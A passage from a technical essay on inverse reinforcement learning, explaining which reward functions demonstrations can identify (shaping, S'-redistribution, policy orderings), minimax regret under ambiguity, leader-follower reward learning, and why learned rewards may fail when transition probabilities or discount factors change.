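where the expectation is over the next state s'. Suppose a treatment cures nine patients in ten. A reward of 10 for a cure and 0 for a failure has an expected value of 9. So does a reward of 0 for a cure and 90 for a failure. No record of how often a physician chooses this treatment can distinguish the two, strange as the second would be as a description of medicine.

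The proof uses the occupancy measure, whose entry for (s, a, s') is the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, multiplied by τ(s' | s, a). The return therefore depends on the rewards for the different successors of s and a only through their average, weighted by τ. If that average is unchanged, so is the return of every policy. Rewards for transitions with probability zero can change in any way. Unlike the argument for shaping, this one relies on the particular transition probabilities, so it fails if the cure rate changes.

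Many papers, including Cao et al.'s, avoid S'-redistribution by letting the reward depend only on the state and action. This loses no generality in a fixed environment, because one can replace R(s, a, s') with its expected value over s', r(s, a). Shaping then adds γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) to r(s, a).

### What a softmax demonstrator leaves open

How much more the feasible set contains depends on the demonstrator model. The calculation is easiest for a maximum causal entropy agent. Write V_soft(s) for α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)/α), the smooth maximum from the definition of Q_soft. Taking the logarithm of the agent's policy gives α log π(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). Since Q_soft(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expectation of V_soft at the next state, we can solve for the reward:

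r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V_soft(s) − γE[V_soft(s')]

Unlimited demonstrations determine the first term on the right but not V_soft. If two rewards produce the same policy, this first term is the same for both, so subtracting one reward from the other leaves only a potential shaping term.

Cao and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any choice of one number per state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has those numbers as its soft values. With n states and k actions, the reward r consists of nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) free probabilities because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves n numbers undetermined, which matches the free choice of one number per state.

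For example, setting all the soft values to zero makes the reward α log π. In the corridor with α = 10, this gives about (−7.1, −11.1, −17.1), which is the true reward minus 17.1. The learner only takes the logarithm of the agent's choice frequencies and multiplies it by α, but no reward function fits the data better.

Econometricians knew the result earlier. Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002. Kang also gives a short proof that shaping does not change the softmax policy. In the sign convention used here, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the soft Q-value of every action in state s. The softmax depends only on differences between the soft Q-values of actions in the same state, so Φ(s) cancels.

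With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the reward is ambiguous in the same ways. For both models, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards give the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Scaling up the reward changes the policy, because a softmax agent then chooses the highest-value actions more often. With β = 0.1, doubling the reward to (20, 12, 0) raises the probability of entering A from 49% to 63%. But a learner that must estimate both β and the reward can't determine the reward's scale, because halving β exactly cancels the effect of doubling the reward.

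### Why an optimal demonstrator gives away less

An optimal agent's choices show which action is best, but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues describe the resulting freedom as an optimality-preserving transformation. To construct one, first pick any number ψ(s) for each state, to serve as its new optimal value. Then choose the new reward R′ so that

E[R′(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for all the others. The free numbers ψ(s) play the same part as the soft values above. What's new is that the shortfall of each suboptimal action can now be anything greater than zero.

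A softmax demonstrator's choices determine those shortfalls. In the corridor with β = 0.1, the agent enters A 49% of the time and B 33% of the time, so the gap between their rewards is 10 × log(0.49/0.33), or about 4. The frequencies of B and C likewise give a gap of 6. The learner therefore recovers the rewards (10, 6, 0) up to an added constant. If the agent were optimal and always entered A, the learner would find out only that A is worth more than either B or C.

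Even this assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability, so that any action it never takes must be worse. If the demonstrator can break ties arbitrarily, the strict inequality becomes a weak one, and rewards such as (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 0) are feasible again. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such a demonstrator does not even determine which policies are optimal.

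An agent's mistakes can help the learner identify the reward. Skalse and colleagues find that this also holds when people compare pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrating a task. Noisy comparisons can determine the reward more precisely than noiseless ones, because the error rate depends on the difference between the two trajectories' returns.

I would be careful about treating this as practical advice to prefer sloppy demonstrators, though, because the benefit depends on assuming the right form of noise and having enough data to measure rare mistakes.

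With β = 1 instead of 0.1, the agent in the corridor enters room C only about once in 22,000 visits, so a thousand recordings will probably contain no example of it, and the learner can't estimate how bad C is. As β grows, the softmax demonstrator's data become as uninformative as the optimal demonstrator's.

Recorded trajectories can leave more reward functions possible than the complete policy does. A softmax agent takes every action with some probability, so with unlimited recordings, only the rewards for transitions it can never reach stay unconstrained. An optimal agent may avoid large parts of the environment. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state MDP always starts in s2, where it earns 1 per step, and never leaves. The reward for staying in s1 could then be 1,000 per step, as long as the reward for moving there is below −8,990. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that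 rewards in unvisited states can vary greatly but not arbitrarily, because the rewards for transitions into those states must be low enough that the agent still avoids them.

### When do two rewards rank all policies alike?

Two common policy-invariance criteria define when two reward functions are equivalent. The stronger criterion requires that they produce the same ordering of policies, and the weaker one requires only that they have the same optimal policies.

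Skalse and colleagues left the stronger version to future work. Skalse and Abate settle it for MDPs with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable. In these MDPs, two rewards order all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution. The proofs above show that these changes preserve the ordering. Counting dimensions shows why no other changes do.

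Return is linear in the occupancy measure, and if two linear functions rank the points of a convex set alike, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant on that set. So if R̂ and R rank policies alike, R̂ = cR + D, where c is positive and D gives every policy the same return. A reward on transitions has n²k entries, and occupancy measures vary in n(k − 1) independent directions, one for each free probability in the policy. D's return can't change along any of these directions, which leaves D with n²k − n(k − 1) degrees of freedom. S'-redistribution accounts for nk(n − 1) of these and shaping for n. The two don't overlap, because only the zero potential leaves every expected reward unchanged. Their sum is exactly n²k − n(k − 1), so every D is a combination of the two. In the two-state MDP, the reward has eight entries. Redistribution accounts for four degrees of freedom and shaping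 for two, so behaviour can depend on only the remaining two.

The policy ordering contains more information than a ranking of outcomes. The rewards (10, 6, 0) and (10, 5, 0) rank the three rooms the same way, but they order some policies differently. A policy that enters A 55% of the time and C otherwise earns 5.5 under both rewards, while always entering B earns 6 under the first and 5 under the second. Because policies can randomise, the ordering determines the relative sizes of the gaps between the rooms' rewards, leaving only the zero point and the unit undetermined.

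Two rewards can share optimal policies under much weaker conditions than they need to order all policies the same way. The rewards (10, 6, 0) and (10, 0, 6) for rooms A, B and C have the same optimal policies, though no scaling and shift turns one into the other. Two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. Skalse and Abate show that, except in an MDP with one state and two actions, there are always rewards that agree on the optimal policies but disagree on the ordering. An optimal demonstrator can sometimes still reveal the ordering. If it enters both A and B and never C, the learner knows that A and B tie and that C is worse, which determines the full ordering in the three-room example.

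A correctly modelled softmax demonstrator always determines the ordering, so every reward in its feasible set is harmless for planning in the same environment.

### Continuous states and actions

Robots have continuous states and actions, such as joint angles and torques, rather than finite lists of them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the softmax result to Borel spaces, a very general class that includes spaces of continuous positions and velocities. In this setting, the agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus over a fixed number of steps, and the reward depends on the state, action and time step.

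They prove that adding a function h to the reward leaves the distribution of the agent's trajectories unchanged exactly when h is a shaping term plus a function that is zero almost surely along those trajectories. The almost-surely-zero function is new. In a continuous space, the agent has probability zero of hitting any exact point, so the reward at that point can be anything. The potential may also change from step to step, provided it is zero after the last one. The sum then telescopes as before and leaves only a constant that depends on the start state. The theorem concerns what an entropy-regularised expert's behaviour determines, and doesn't extend Skalse and Abate's policy-ordering theorem for finite MDPs.

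Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a test for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The weight changes that can't be detected from demonstrations are exactly the directions in which the optimal regularised value has zero curvature. These directions don't depend on the true weights. If there are none, the weights are unambiguous, because no combination of the features amounts to a shaping term.

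### How algorithms pick one reward

An IRL algorithm usually has to return a single reward function, so it needs a rule for choosing among the members of the feasible set. Econometricians typically use an anchor action, meaning an action in each state whose reward they fix at zero. Kang shows how the rest of the reward follows for a softmax agent with α = 1. The log-probabilities of the actions give the differences between their Q-values. At the anchor action a_s, the unknown reward drops out, which leaves an equation for the soft values alone:

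V_soft(s) = γE[V_soft(s')] − log π(a_s | s)

where the expectation assumes that the agent takes the anchor action. This has a unique solution. Once the learner has V_soft, it can compute every Q-value and then every reward.

The reward function a learner returns depends on the anchor. The table uses the earlier two-state MDP, with a softmax demonstrator whose true reward is 1 for each step that begins in s2. It shows what a learner with perfect data would return under three anchoring rules.

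| Transition | True reward | Anchor: stay | Anchor: move | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 to s1 | 0 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.02 |
| s2 to s1 | 1 | −9 | 0 | −0.02 |
| s2 to s2 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The agent seems to care only about crossing between the states when "stay" is the anchor, and only about where it stays when "move" is the anchor. Both rewards produce exactly the same behaviour as the true reward.

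The last column is the member of the class with the smallest sum of squares. Skalse and Abate prove that every class has exactly one such member, which makes it a convenient standard representative. Minimising the largest absolute entry instead doesn't always give a unique member, since several can tie.

Sparsity is another popular preference, on the grounds that people probably care about few things, but it doesn't help much here. The true reward and both anchored rewards have exactly two nonzero entries, so counting zeros can't separate them. The usual substitute, minimising the sum of absolute values, selects the "move" column, with a total of 0.95 against 2 for the true reward. A preference for low rank doesn't help much either. Written as tables with a row for each state and a column for each action, all four rewards have rank one, so one row is a multiple of the other. The shaped reward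 from the earlier example, with Φ(s2) = 5, has rank two, so this rule would at least exclude it.

For optimal demonstrators, Ng and Russell proposed a maximum margin rule, which a linear programme can solve. Cao and colleagues describe it as choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In the two-state MDP with state rewards between −1 and 1, the margin in each state is 0.9 × (R(s2) − R(s1)), so the rule returns (−1, 1), although the true reward is (0, 1). The bounds alone determine the size of the returned rewards. Ng and Russell also suggested subtracting a weighted penalty on the sum of absolute rewards. If the rule maximises the sum of the two states' margins minus this penalty, it returns the zero reward when the penalty's weight exceeds 1.8.

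Some IRL algorithms choose among the possible reward functions through an implicit assumption. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy IRL, in its common trajectory-based form, treats the value function as constant. It therefore learns the reward that would explain the behaviour if the demonstrator were myopic, whether or not they were planning ahead.

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", because every softmax policy still has a reward that satisfies it. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state is a restriction. In the two-state MDP it leaves only an additive constant undetermined, but most softmax policies there have no state-only reward that explains them. The data can therefore conflict with a restriction but not with a normalisation, so they can't support one normalisation over another. Any given recording has the same probability under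 every reward in the table. Under each of these rewards, starting from s1, moving to s2 and staying there is also worth 9 more than never leaving s1. The analyst chooses whether "stay" or "move" gets the zero, but that difference of 9 is a finding about the agent.

An anchor can provide information if it comes from a source other than the behaviour. In John Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the analyst specifies its payoff. The other rewards have a meaningful zero point if the analyst takes that payoff from an invoice, but not if the analyst sets it to zero for convenience.

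## When does the remaining ambiguity cost anything?

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. If an optimal agent always enters room A when the doors to A, B and C are open, a learner facing the same three doors can choose A without knowing how B compares with C. But the demonstrations are useless to a learner that has to report whether the agent prefers B or C. To find out whether the ambiguity matters for a particular use, one can check whether every reward in the feasible set leads to the same result, or calculate how much the learner could lose by acting on the wrong one.

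### Ambiguity tolerance

Skalse and colleagues treat the data and the intended use as two functions of the reward. Let f(R) be what the learner would observe, given unlimited data, if the true reward were R. Let g(R) be the result someone wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. A sensible learner ends up with some R̂ for which f(R̂) = f(R), but it could be any such reward. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

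f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. In other words, rewards that the data can't tell apart must also give the same result. If f(R) is the agent's favourite room, choosing a door in the same corridor tolerates the ambiguity and ranking B against C does not.

Under this definition, ambiguity in one object carries over to anything computed from it. The optimal Q-values determine the Boltzmann-rational policy, so if the Q-values leave the reward too ambiguous for some purpose, the policy does too, and this needs no separate proof.

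Two sources of data can also complement each other. Suppose an optimal agent enters A, and a second person says which of B and C is better. Neither fact follows from the other, and together they rank all three rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever neither source determines the other. They add that most kinds of data from a single environment seem to leave similar ambiguity, so combining them may not reduce it much.

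By this test, most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment they came from. The notable exception is error-free comparisons between trajectories, which reveal only an order. They can't distinguish (10, 6, 0) from (10, 5, 0). If an agent had to choose between B and a gamble with a 55% chance of A and a 45% chance of C, B would be better under the first reward and the gamble under the second. The comparisons would therefore fail the test, although confusing the two rewards would lose the agent only 0.5 on average. They would fail in the same way if the true reward were (10, 9, 0), where gambling would lose 3.5.

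### How invariance and regret are related

Take one true reward R and one learned reward R̂. If they order all policies alike, the same policies come out on top. If the same policies are on top, every policy that maximises Ĵ also maximises J, so the agent loses nothing however the solver breaks ties. Hence

same policy ordering ⟹ same optimal policies ⟹ worst-case regret of 0

Neither arrow can be reversed. The rewards (10, 6, 0) and (10, 0, 6) share an optimal policy but not an ordering. Similarly, a worst-case regret of 0 doesn't imply the same optimal policies. If the true reward is (10, 10, 0) and the learned reward is (10, 6, 0), the agent enters A and loses nothing, even though entering B is optimal only under the true reward. Zero worst-case regret requires only that every optimal policy under R̂ is also optimal under R. If we swap the two rewards, the solver may break the tie in favour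 of B, and the agent then loses 4.

The converse holds if the worst-case regret is 0 whichever of the two rewards is the true one. Each reward's optimal policies then include all of the other's, so the two sets are equal. If the learner may return any reward in the feasible set, and any reward in the set may be the true one, the regret is 0 in every case exactly when all the rewards in the set have the same optimal policies.

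Similarly, if the all-pairs version of regret is 0, a policy whose return under R̂ is at least as high as another's is never worse under R. Policies that tie under R̂ must therefore tie under R. Since both returns are linear in the occupancy measure, J is then a constant plus a non-negative multiple of Ĵ. So either the two rewards order all policies the same way, or all policies have the same true return. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ordering may be prudent because training may not find an optimum.

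The two standards are nearly equivalent when an evaluator requires a loss of exactly 0. They differ when a small loss is acceptable, or when the learner can choose its policy knowing the whole feasible set.

### Matching the demonstrator is enough to imitate it

Imitation is the clearest case of low regret without identification. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = w · φ(s, a, s'), where nobody knows the weights w but their length ‖w‖₂ is at most 1. Write F(π) for the expected discounted feature totals of a policy:

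F(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Since return is linear in the reward, J(π) = w · F(π). Let π_E be the demonstrator's policy and π̂ the learner's, and suppose that their feature totals are within ε of each other in L2 distance. Then

|J(π_E) − J(π̂)| = |w · (F(π_E) − F(π̂))| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖F(π_E) − F(π̂)‖₂ ≤ ε

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The resulting bound underlies Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning. If the demonstrator is optimal, the learner's regret is at most ε, whatever the weights are. If the demonstrator's own regret is δ, the learner's regret is at most ε + δ.

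In the corridor example, each room has one feature, which equals 1 when the agent enters that room. The feature totals are therefore the three entry probabilities. The demonstrator always enters A, and an imitator enters A, B and C with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The distance between the two lists of probabilities is √0.0006, or about 0.0245. The true reward (10, 6, 0) has a length of 11.66, so the imitator can lose at most 11.66 × 0.0245, or about 0.29. Its actual loss is 0.14. The bound would be the same for (10, 0, 6), (0, 6, 10) or any other reward of that length, so the imitator doesn't need to know which of them is true.

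The guarantee depends on how we limit the weights. If each of the k weights lies between −1 and 1, the weight vector can have length up to √k, so the bound grows to √k ε.

It also depends on having the right features. Suppose the weighted sum misses the true reward by up to η at each step, perhaps because it has no feature for passenger comfort. The missing part can change each policy's return by up to η/(1 − γ), so it can add as much as 2η/(1 − γ) to the loss. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the extra loss can reach 2, and matching the known features more closely does not reduce it.

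The bound does not help a researcher who wants to know the reward itself, which is the main use Skalse and Abate have in mind.

### From a yes-or-no test to a number

Lazzati and Metelli raise two objections to the ambiguity-tolerance test. First, checking whether all feasible rewards are equivalent is hard except for simple kinds of data and simple uses. Second, the data fail the test if even one feasible reward is not equivalent to the rest, however small the resulting loss would be.

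Their replacement starts from feedback, which they define as any statement that confines the true reward to a known set. Examples are "this policy is optimal", "this policy is within t of optimal" and "this trajectory is worth no more than that one". The feasible set contains the rewards compatible with every statement, so adding feedback can shrink it but never enlarge it.

An application consists of a set of possible outputs and a loss L(R, x), which measures how bad output x is if the true reward is R. For planning, x is a policy and L is its regret. If a cost limit applies, regret compares x with the best policy that respects the limit. For estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another, x is a number and L is how far x is from the true difference in return.

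According to Lazzati and Metelli, most algorithms take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. There is no general reason why this should keep the true loss small, and the algorithms provide no estimate of how large the loss might be. Lazzati and Metelli instead extend their minimax choice, which minimises the largest loss over the feasible set, from regret to any such L. They call the resulting loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application:

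Uninformativeness = min over x of [ max over feasible R of L(R, x) ]

The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any output can achieve across the feasible rewards. If it is 0.02, some output has regret of at most 0.02 whichever feasible reward is true. If it is too large, the learner needs more feedback or must accept a weaker guarantee.

When the choice is between two options, we can work out the answer by hand. Suppose option 1 could be better than option 2 by at most b, and option 2 could be better than option 1 by at most c. An agent that takes option 1 with probability p loses b(1 − p) on average in the first of these extremes and cp in the other. Raising p reduces one loss and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That gives

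p = b/(b + c), with a minimax regret of bc/(b + c)

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their objection with three actions and two feasible rewards, (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0). The two rewards have different optimal actions, so they fail the equivalence test for any positive Δ. But an agent that always takes the first action loses at most Δ, which may be tiny. They suggest that mixing the first two actions with equal probability would be better still, but that mixture loses 0.5 if the true reward is (1, 0, 0). The formula, with b = 1 and c = Δ, gives a probability of 1/(1 + Δ) for the first action and a regret of Δ/(1 + Δ). For Δ = 0.1, the agent takes the first action 91% of the time and loses at most 0.091. The error about the equal mixture doesn't affect their argument, since always taking the first action is nearly as good as the mixture the formula gives.

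### Three rooms, with A open and closed

Suppose that every room is worth between 0 and 1 and that an optimal agent has entered A. The feasible set then contains every reward under which A is worth at least as much as either B or C. This is a third of all possible rewards, so the learner knows little about the reward. But always entering A has a regret of 0 under all of them, so the minimax regret is 0 when all doors are open.

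A learner that picked an arbitrary member of the same set could do much worse. It might pick (0, 0, 0), break the tie by entering C, and lose 1 if the true reward is (1, 0, 0). Lazzati and Metelli prove that over H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the minimax regret can be 0 while an arbitrary feasible reward leads to a loss of H, the largest possible.

This example also fails the invariance criterion, because (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) have different sets of optimal policies. Lazzati and Metelli write that their condition reduces to the test of Skalse and colleagues when the permitted loss is 0. That holds if every feasible reward has a single optimal policy. When policies can tie for optimal, a loss of 0 requires only that the same policy be optimal under every feasible reward.

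If A is closed, either of the remaining rooms could be better than the other by as much as 1, so b = c = 1. The formula gives a fair coin toss, as it did on the earlier scale of 0 to 10, here with a minimax regret of 0.5.

More information about B and C reduces the minimax regret. If the learner discovers that C is worth at most 0.4, the formula gives a 71% chance of entering B and a regret of 0.29. A reliable report that B is at least as good as C reduces the regret to 0.

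A learner that has to deliver a reward function instead of a policy can't guarantee even the 0.5. If its reward favours B or C, the agent will always pick that room, which may be the worse one. If its reward treats them as equal, a solver could still break the tie by picking the worse room every time. The worst-case regret is therefore 1 whichever reward the learner delivers, because an ordinary reward function can't make an agent choose at random.

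This changes when a compromise action is available. Lazzati and Metelli consider two feasible rewards, (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), for three available actions. A reward that makes the third action best limits the loss to 0.5, although neither feasible reward makes it optimal. The safest reward to act on can thus be one that the data rule out as the true reward. This is awkward for anyone who wants one reward function both to guide action and to explain the demonstrator's behaviour.

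### An algorithm for comparing two policies

A minimax choice is harder to compute in a large MDP than in a corridor. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another under a person's unknown reward. It accepts three kinds of feedback: demonstrations within a stated distance of optimal, comparisons between trajectories, and comparisons between policies. For a policy comparison, a person might watch videos of two drivers and say which drives better.

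The difference in return between the two policies is linear in the reward, so as the reward varies over the feasible set, the difference covers an interval from a smallest value m to a largest value M. The best guess is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its largest possible error is half the interval's length, (M − m)/2. Finding m and finding M are both convex optimisation problems, so any local optimum is also global. They are convex because the constraints from comparisons are linear in the reward, and those from demonstrations involve the best achievable return, which is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex.

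Rob-ReL first estimates from recordings how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. For each environment with demonstrations, it also explores to estimate the transition probabilities. It then searches for m and M by repeatedly adjusting the reward and the penalties for violating the feedback.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error of the final guess exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, and the algorithm estimates the uninformativeness to within ε. The number of recordings required grows as SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and ξ is the margin by which at least one reward satisfies all the feedback. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many recordings.

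No policy can be better than optimal, so no reward can satisfy "this demonstrator is exactly optimal" with a margin of ξ. The guarantee therefore covers only demonstrators who are allowed to fall short of optimal by at least ξ. As ξ approaches 0, the number of recordings in the bound grows without limit.

In the experiment, a simulated person called Alice values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. An agent moves among three lanes for five steps and collects the value of the items it passes. Rob-ReL received six pieces of feedback consistent with these values and had to estimate how much Alice prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The correct answer was 0.39. The algorithm found an interval from −0.62 to 1.02, so it estimated the midpoint, 0.20, with a possible error of up to 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could have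 been wrong by up to 1.64.

The actual error of 0.19 looks small compared with these limits, but the interval contains 0, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice prefers. That is useful to know, and a single learned reward wouldn't have shown it. The experiment is a small proof of concept, and it didn't test the guarantee for limited data because Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities.

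For this loss, the minimax approach can gain at most a factor of two, which is the difference between 0.82 and 1.64. Lazzati and Metelli prove the corresponding limit for choosing among rewards whenever the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as an ordinary distance does. Regret is not symmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality, which is why the gain could be unlimited in the corridor with A open.

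### The worst case or the average?

The natural alternative to the minimax rule is to minimise expected regret, as a Bayesian learner would. Lazzati and Metelli reject this for their setting because they assume the learner has only a feasible set of rewards, with no probability distribution over them.

The two rules can give very different regret figures for the same situation. Suppose that A is closed, and that before seeing any data the learner considered all room values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Given that A is the best of the three rooms, its expected value is 0.75. The values of B and C are then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and A's value, so the better of the two is worth, on average, a sixth of A's value more than B. Always entering B therefore has an expected regret of 0.125, as does always entering C or tossing a coin. The Bayesian learner has no reason to randomise,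 and its expected regret is a quarter of the minimax figure of 0.5.

The Bayesian and minimax rules can also recommend opposite actions. Suppose B is better than C by 0.1 with probability 0.99, and C is better by 1 with probability 0.01. The Bayesian learner enters B and has an expected regret of 0.01. The minimax rule doesn't use the probabilities and, with b = 0.1 and c = 1, enters C 91% of the time. This limits the regret to 0.091 in either case, but the expected regret is also 0.091, nine times that of the Bayesian. Whether the lower worst-case regret justifies the higher expected regret depends on what a loss of 1 means. It probably doesn't for a robot that sorts parcels, but it may for a physician if that loss is a patient's death.

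The minimax rule depends on assumptions about how large rewards can be. In the corridor, the coin toss depends on the limit of 1 for both rooms. If we allow C to be worth up to 10 and keep B's limit at 1, the rule enters C ten times out of eleven, without any new evidence about C. Because the bounds of the feasible set can determine the learner's choice, a minimax learner has to justify them, just as a Bayesian has to justify a distribution.

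A narrower model of the demonstrator also makes the feedback look more informative. When all doors are open, always entering A has a worst-case regret of 0 if we assume the agent was exactly optimal, and 0.1 if we allow that it was up to 0.1 short of optimal. Lazzati and Metelli accept the narrower assumption as long as it seems realistic enough, but the smaller regret then doesn't account for the risk that the assumption is false.

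Lazzati and Metelli also mention an intermediate approach by Brown and colleagues, which keeps the probability distribution but replaces the average loss with a risk measure that can give bad outcomes extra weight. If even a rough distribution is defensible, this seems better than discarding the probabilities. The minimax value is still worth reporting, because comparing the two results shows how much of the apparent safety depends on the prior.

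### When another player responds

So far, the learner has used the reward to act in place of the demonstrator. In a game, it may use an opponent's reward to predict how that opponent will respond. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds. Their example is a ranger service that sets patrols and poachers who react to them. The leader knows its own reward and infers the follower's from the follower's choices. The follower chooses each action with a probability given by a softmax over the actions' average rewards against the leader's policy.

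Bergerault and colleagues look for a reward that predicts the follower's responses well enough for the leader to choose a good policy, rather than trying to recover the follower's exact reward. They call this strategic identifiability. They measure the leader's loss, which is the gap between the best return it could achieve against a responding follower and the return of the policy it chose using the learned reward.

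The proof that passive observation can fail uses two small games. The leader shows a red or blue signal, and the follower goes left or right. The leader gets 1 if the follower goes left and 0 otherwise. The table shows one version of the two possible follower rewards.

| Follower's reward for going left / right | Leader shows red | Leader shows blue |
|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.75 |
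| Second possibility | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.25 |

If the leader has always shown each signal half the time, going left and going right are both worth 0.5 on average under either possibility, so the follower chooses each equally often. No number of these observations can show which possibility is true. If the softmax multiplies rewards by 10, a leader that now commits to red gets the follower to go left 99.3% of the time under the first possibility and 0.7% of the time under the second, so a wrong guess gives the leader a regret of 0.987.

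Bergerault and colleagues show that a pair of follower rewards like this exists for any policy the leader keeps repeating. No algorithm that observes only responses to that policy can guarantee a loss below a certain positive constant with probability above one half. This constant depends only on how reliably the follower picks better actions.

Ordinary regret would not measure this problem, because it compares the leader's policy with the best alternative while holding the follower's behaviour fixed. In this game, the leader's reward depends only on what the follower does, so every policy has an ordinary regret of 0.

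The leader can remedy this by trying other policies. If it shows red once and the follower goes left, that multiplies the odds of the first possibility over the second by about 148. Even then, the leader can't learn everything about the follower's reward. Adding 5 to both of the follower's rewards against red would never change its behaviour, whatever the leader did, so the leader can't detect the 5 and doesn't need to know about it.

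Bergerault and colleagues propose an algorithm that automates this search. After each response, it finds the follower reward that makes all the responses so far most likely. It then chooses the policy whose response should be most informative about what remains uncertain. After K rounds, the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate on the hardest games.

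They also tested it in a simulated anti-poaching game, with 50 runs per method. The method roughly matched or beat all the alternatives, which included showing random policies and learning from players who already knew the game's equilibrium. The simulated poachers followed the softmax rule exactly, so the test shows the value of choosing informative patrols but doesn't show how real poachers would respond.

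The guarantee requires a warm-up phase before the K rounds begin. The length of this phase grows exponentially with the product of how reliably the follower picks better actions and the size of its reward weights. When that product is 5, the exponential factor alone is about 22,000. As in the corridor, a follower that rarely makes mistakes is hard to learn from. Bergerault and colleagues note that the algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none in practice, though the theorem doesn't cover that case.

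## Does low regret carry over to a changed environment?

Suppose a robot must choose between a gamble and a safe option. Under the true reward, the safe option gives 7, and the gamble gives 10 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The odds are even, so the gamble's expected reward is 5. A learner infers a reward that gives 7 for the safe option and 5 for the gamble, whether it wins or loses. Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, so they satisfy both policy-invariance criteria, and the learned reward has zero regret in this environment however we define regret.

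Then the odds improve to a 90% chance of winning. The gamble is now worth 9, but the learned reward still assigns it 5, so the robot takes the safe option, worth 7, and its regret is 2. Since 7 is also the lowest return available, the normalised regret has gone from 0 to 1.

The learned reward differs from the true one by an S'-redistribution, which preserves the expected reward over next states only under the transition probabilities it was constructed for.

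### What one environment can't guarantee

Let τ₁ be the transition probabilities in the environment where the demonstrations were collected, and τ₂ those in the new environment. Suppose that S'-redistribution under τ₁ leaves the data unchanged, as it does for all three standard demonstrator models. Skalse and Abate prove that if τ₁ and τ₂ differ for even one state and action, two rewards exist that produce identical data under τ₁ but have different optimal policies under τ₂.

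The proof takes a state and action for which the probabilities differ and looks at the rewards for the possible next states. The data constrain only their average under τ₁, while planning in the new environment uses their average under τ₂. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so we can choose the two averages independently. For the gamble this means solving

0.5 × win + 0.5 × lose = 5

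0.9 × win + 0.1 × lose = v

which has a solution for every v. Setting v = 9 gives the true payoffs of 10 and 0, v = 5 gives the learned payoffs of 5 and 5, and v = 1 gives payoffs of 0 and 10, as if the robot's owner wanted to lose.

Even a tiny change in the odds can cause substantial regret. Payoffs of 205 for winning and −195 for losing also average 5 at even odds, but they average 9 when the gamble wins 51% of the time. A robot with these payoffs would then gamble and incur a regret of 1.9, because the gamble is truly worth only 5.1.

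The same thing can happen with every action at once. Skalse and Abate describe a grid whose edges wrap around and whose floor is slippery. An agent trying to go right moves directly right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any with a leftward component. Another gives −1 for a move directly right, 2 for a diagonal move to the right, and the negatives of these for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the floor dries, the agent's best action under the second reward function changes from right to left.

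Skalse and Abate also measure how far apart such rewards can be, using a distance that compares how two rewards order policies and has a maximum of 1. Whatever policy the learner observes, the feasible set contains pairs of rewards whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1.

They prove a similar theorem for a changed discount factor. It applies to any data that potential shaping leaves unchanged, provided that in at least one state the agent's action affects where it goes next. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or through a waypoint, and we add 90 to the reward for entering the waypoint and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, these changes add 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0 to the value of the detour. With γ = 0.89, they add 1. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, they would add 1,000.

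In general, let the potential be X in one state and 0 elsewhere, and build the shaping term with the old discount factor γ₁. Write N for a policy's discounted number of entries into that state under the new factor γ₂, and p for the probability of starting there. The agent collects γ₁X for each entry and loses X for each visit, and its discounted number of visits is p + γ₂N. The total is therefore

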